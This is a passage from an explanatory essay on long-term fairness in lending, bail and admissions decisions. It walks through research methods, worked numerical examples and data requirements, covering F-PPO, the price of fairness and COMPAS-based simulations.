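Suppose the program has recently approved 80 of 100 qualified applicants from A (80 percent) and 42 of 60 from B (70 percent). The next qualified applicant from B has a 45 percent chance of approval and loses the draw. Refusing this person would lower B's rate to 68.9 percent, and approving them would raise it to 70.5 percent. The applicant's probabilities of approval and refusal, 0.45 and 0.55, differ by 0.10, so the program reverses the refusal if τ is 0.2 but keeps it if τ is 0.05.

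A low τ protects the bank's profit because it allows reversals only when approval and rejection were almost equally likely. In the lending experiment, τ starts at zero and rises during training. By round 100, the program can reverse any decision where the chance of approval was between 14 and 86 percent. By round 350, it can reverse almost any decision, so fairness among recent applicants can override a nearly certain decision about the current one.

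The second mechanism changes what the program learns from its decisions. It measures the earth mover's distance between the groups' credit scores before and after each decision, and adjusts the credit that the decision gets:

| | Scores move closer together | Scores move further apart |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap of at most 0.05 | Extra credit | No adjustment |
| Equal opportunity gap above 0.05 | No adjustment | Penalty |

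Hu and colleagues chose this distance because reducing it makes later decisions fairer. They prove that if a policy's chance of approval changes gradually with the score, the difference between the groups' approval rates is at most the distance multiplied by the policy's steepest rate of change. If the chance of approval rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points per point of score, and the distance is 20 points, the rates differ by at most 4 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover sharp cut-offs. If everyone in A had a score of 651 and everyone in B had 649, a cut-off at 650 would approve everyone in A and no one in B.

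In the simulated bank, Hu and colleagues' method, F-PPO, kept the equal opportunity gap below 0.1. A bank that maximized profit under equal opportunity at every step did too, as did an earlier learning method that penalized unfair decisions. But F-PPO had the smallest gap between the groups' scores, and that gap kept shrinking, while the gap in scores grew under the earlier method. All the banks earned similar amounts. When Hu and colleagues removed the first mechanism, the second could not keep decisions fair during training.

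Despite this success, the method can give different decisions to two applicants with the same score depending on who applied before them, which the totals don't show. It also accepts gaps of several percentage points and measures them over a window of applicants, so it doesn't guarantee exact fairness at any moment.

More importantly, the second mechanism makes no adjustment when the two kinds of fairness conflict. In the two-group model, accepting 25 percent of A and 75 percent of B violates equal opportunity by 50 points, so the mechanism would not reward the program for bringing the groups closer together. It also would not penalize an equal lottery that let a gap open. The problem is milder in Hu and colleagues' simulated bank, because a credit score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups and responds to loans in the same way. Their method is good at finding policies that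 serve both goals, but it offers no way to choose between the goals when no such policy exists.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest a related approach in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. The decision-maker must be fair at every step, but it can steer the population toward states where it gives up less to be fair. For example, a bank that must approve equal shares of two groups loses less profit once the groups are equally likely to repay. The bank therefore has a financial reason to help the group with the lower repayment rate improve.

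### The price of fairness

How much an institution has to give up also depends on when it adds up the costs. Jabbari and Wang define the *price of fairness* as the share of its best possible gain that an institution loses by being fair, in the worst case:

price of fairness = the largest possible value of 1 − (best gain with fairness) / (best gain without it)

They prove that, under their limit on the difference between the groups' mean scores, the loss from fairness in a single round approaches 100 percent as the permitted difference approaches zero. This can happen even when the groups' score distributions are nearly identical.

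For example, suppose 1 percent of group A have a score of 600 and a 90 percent chance of repaying, while everyone else in both groups has a score of 500 and is too risky to lend to. The group means then differ by one point. With Liu and colleagues' score changes, lending to the good borrowers would raise A's mean by about half a point. If the requirement permits a difference of only one point, the bank can't lend to any of them, and it loses its entire profit. The bank could offset the rise by also making harmful loans to other people in A, which would lower their scores, but Jabbari and Wang rule out this form of leveling down.

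Over many rounds, the bank can also lend to applicants just below its break-even point if a loan would raise their scores on average. Jabbari and Wang call these applicants "investment candidates". Suppose the bank lends to 100 of them, each with a 75 percent chance of repaying. Those who repay have an 85 percent chance of repaying the next loan and a 90 percent chance after that, while those who default get no more loans.

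| Round | Borrowers | Defaults | Bank's gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | 75 | 11 | +19 | −6 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | +32 | +26 |

Jabbari and Wang describe the early loss as a "down payment". Their investment policies lend to people in both groups whose scores are likely to rise. Scores have a maximum, which most of these borrowers eventually reach, so the gap between the groups shrinks. The bank loses money only while the borrowers' scores are still rising, so the loss becomes a negligible share of its total gain.

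The proofs need strong assumptions. When scores change after every loan, Jabbari and Wang assume that everyone the policy might select has a very small chance of failing, and that each success cuts this chance by at least two thirds. That excludes the borrowers in the table, a quarter of whom default in the first round. Another theorem drops these conditions but requires the bank to select each person many times before it updates their score. With a gain of 75 points, a loss of 150 and 100 rounds, the formula gives over 5,000 selections per update. A shop that lets customers pay later for small purchases might work this way, but a mortgage lender could not.

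Jabbari and Wang's simulation of a million people is more encouraging. Their investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than a myopic policy or either of the two policies that limited the gap in each round. It did so even though the chance of success rose steadily with the score, which breaks one of the assumptions. Fairness may therefore cost little for an institution with enough money to absorb the early losses.

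Some borrowers are still harmed, however. By the end of the third round in the table, the bank is ahead, but about 43 of its 100 borrowers have defaulted. The policies also never select people with the lowest scores, because the bank expects that lending to them would lose money and harm them. Those people stay where they are, so the guarantees hold only if the permitted difference is large enough to allow for this. Jabbari and Wang judge fairness at the end of the period and leave a requirement for every round to future work, so a small loss from fairness in the long run doesn't mean that the loss from requiring it in every round would also be small.

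### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

As described earlier, Valdrighi and colleagues find in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that giving fairness too little weight can leave the lender, its applicants or both worse off once the population has responded. Each policy they compare minimizes a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness

The lender chooses λ, the weight on fairness, using data about the present population.

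Consider an applicant at the lender's break-even point, with an 80 percent chance of repaying. Lending to this person costs nothing on average in the first round. If repayment raises the chance to 88 percent, the next loan brings an expected 0.40. Since the applicant repays the first loan with probability 0.8, accepting them is worth 0.32 in the second round. Refusing them is worth nothing. The general formula for this advantage is

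loss from a default × (chance after repaying − break-even chance)

which is 4 × (0.88 − 0.80) here. It is positive whenever repayment improves an applicant's prospects, so it pays to lower the cut-off slightly.

Whether the whole policy benefits the lender depends on how it treats the advantaged group. Under what Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian fairness, no group's acceptance rate falls. Under egalitarian fairness, the lender can also close the gap by rejecting more people in the advantaged group. In a test on American credit scores, the egalitarian version raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 at one setting. The lender lost good customers in this larger group, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

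The Rawlsian version left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues varied how many points a borrower gained by repaying, but always deducted 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal.

| Points gained by repaying | Values of λ that a fairer policy improves on | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
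| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

When the lender gave fairness no weight, its credit-score cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The more a successful loan helped borrowers, the further the lender could lower the cut-off before the policy stopped being profitable.

These comparisons begin after the population has responded, so they leave out the lender's first-round losses. Those losses grow as the cut-off falls, and a lender that lowered it by 100 points might need several rounds to recover them. Valdrighi and colleagues studied only one round of responses, so their results do not show whether recovery would take that long.

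Valdrighi and colleagues warn that such gains can also come from falling qualifications if the lender counts mistakes instead of money. Suppose an applicant has a 50 percent chance of repaying, so either decision is wrong half the time. If the lender refuses and nothing changes, the expected number of mistakes next time is 0.5. Now suppose it lends, and a default lowers the applicant's chance of repaying to 20 percent while repayment leaves it unchanged. Half of such applicants repay and still have a 50 percent chance. The other half default, and the lender can then refuse them and be wrong only 20 percent of the time. The expected number of mistakes next time falls to 0.35, although nobody is better off and half are worse off.

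Valdrighi and colleagues produced this effect with the credit data by assuming that scores could only fall. As they put more weight on fairness, the lender's accuracy improved, but Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender that counted gains and losses on its loans saw no such improvement.

A fairness measure can improve through harm in the same way. If the measure counts only the qualified people a lender refuses, and refusals damage applicants' prospects more than defaults do, then refusing more people can improve the figure because some of them stop being qualified and are no longer counted. An institution that reports falling costs and greater fairness should therefore also report whether qualification rates have risen. Valdrighi and colleagues add that fairness can be justified even if it doesn't recover its costs.

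### Learning how people respond

All these plans depend on transition probabilities that an institution has to estimate. The reoffending simulation by Rateike and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how much errors in these estimates matter. It uses COMPAS data on 5,278 Americans. A simulated court decides whether to release or jail people before trial. It knows each person's race, age group (one of three) and number of earlier offenses (as one of four ranges). Equal opportunity here means that Black and white people who would not be rearrested within two years are equally likely to be released. The court learns whether someone would be rearrested only if it releases them.

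The researchers compared four courts, each with a limit of 0.01 on the equal opportunity gap. The first knew the true responses. The second estimated them from past decisions and never revised its policy. The third started from a guess and revised its policy eleven times, after each batch of up to 500 people. The fourth started with the past data and updated its estimates for ten steps. All figures except the first court's are averages over five runs.

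| What the court used | Gap at equilibrium | Gaps added up over 200 steps | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known responses | 0.009 | 3.3 | 9.81 |
| Past data only | 0.070 | 13.0 | 9.76 |
| Learning from scratch | 0.080 | 15.4 | 8.35 |
| Past data and updates | 0.010 | 5.1 | 9.35 |

The court that relied on past data lost almost no utility, so it would not have noticed the unfairness by looking at utility alone. The unfairness also persisted, with an average gap of 0.065 over the 200 steps and a slightly larger gap at the end. For the court with known responses, by contrast, nearly half of the total gap came from the period before the population settled.

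Learning from scratch reduced utility by about 15 percent and was no fairer than using past data. The difference between 0.070 and 0.080 is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't show which is worse. Combining past data with updates gave 4 percent less utility than past data alone, and some runs must still have exceeded the fairness limit.

Updating is clearly the best of the realistic options, but it is slow. If the court has to wait two years before each update to find out who was rearrested, ten updates take twenty years. People whose cases come up early also get decisions from the least reliable versions of the policy. The task was easier than a real court's would be, because the learning program started with the information that jail leaves a person's record unchanged.

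Segal and colleagues add that an institution's attitude to uncertainty can affect fairness. They compared colleges that maximized the average result over the plausible responses with colleges that guarded against bad ones. The policy that gave the college better results could be less fair.

### What data would be needed

The COMPAS file describes people at only one time, so Rateike and colleagues had to invent what happened to them next. To use real responses instead, researchers would need records that follow the same people from one decision to the next. Each record would have to include the person's group, their situation before the decision, the decision, the outcome, and their situation afterward. Researchers would also need to know what happened later to refused applicants, including those who never applied again, but a lender's own files usually end with the refusal.

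The outcome also has to measure the right thing. The COMPAS data record whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. If police watch one group more closely, a policy that equalizes release rates across groups for people who aren't rearrested may still leave those rates unequal for people who don't reoffend.

A large dataset can contain little information about some groups. The 5,278 people in the COMPAS data fall into 24 combinations of race, age and record, with an average of about 220 people in each. In one of Rateike and colleagues' further tests, the earlier court had released only 10 percent of Black people in eight of the twelve combinations of age and record. That leaves about 22 observed outcomes in each of those eight, so an estimated rearrest rate could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. In a similar test with 50,000 simulated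 borrowers, records from a lender that had favored one group led to a less fair policy than records from a lender that had approved loans at random, although the gaps were small in both cases.

Random decisions give the clearest evidence about how people respond to decisions, because they separate the effect of acceptance from the reasons for it. They are hard to justify when the stakes are high, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' example of deciding bail by coin flip. Their result suggests a more acceptable experiment. A lender expects to lose almost nothing on applicants near its break-even point, and a loan may help them, so it could hold a lottery among those applicants and follow both winners and losers. The results would apply only to people near the cut-off, but those are the people a small change in policy would affect. The lender could then move the cut-off in stages and repeat the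 lottery at each one.

The two-group model gives an idea of how many people such a study would need. To choose acceptance rates that make the groups equal, an institution with places for half the population has to know how much acceptance helps each group. Suppose it knows the figure for A and estimates the figure for B by comparing unqualified people who win a lottery with those who lose. The true figure for B is 0.10. With 100 winners and 100 losers, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the estimate is one standard error too high, at 0.15, the institution will accept a third of A and two thirds of B, and a permanent gap of about 4 points will remain. With 625 of each, the standard error is 0.02, and an error of that size leaves a gap of less than 2 points. The institution would need to repeat the study whenever it had reason to think responses to acceptance had changed.
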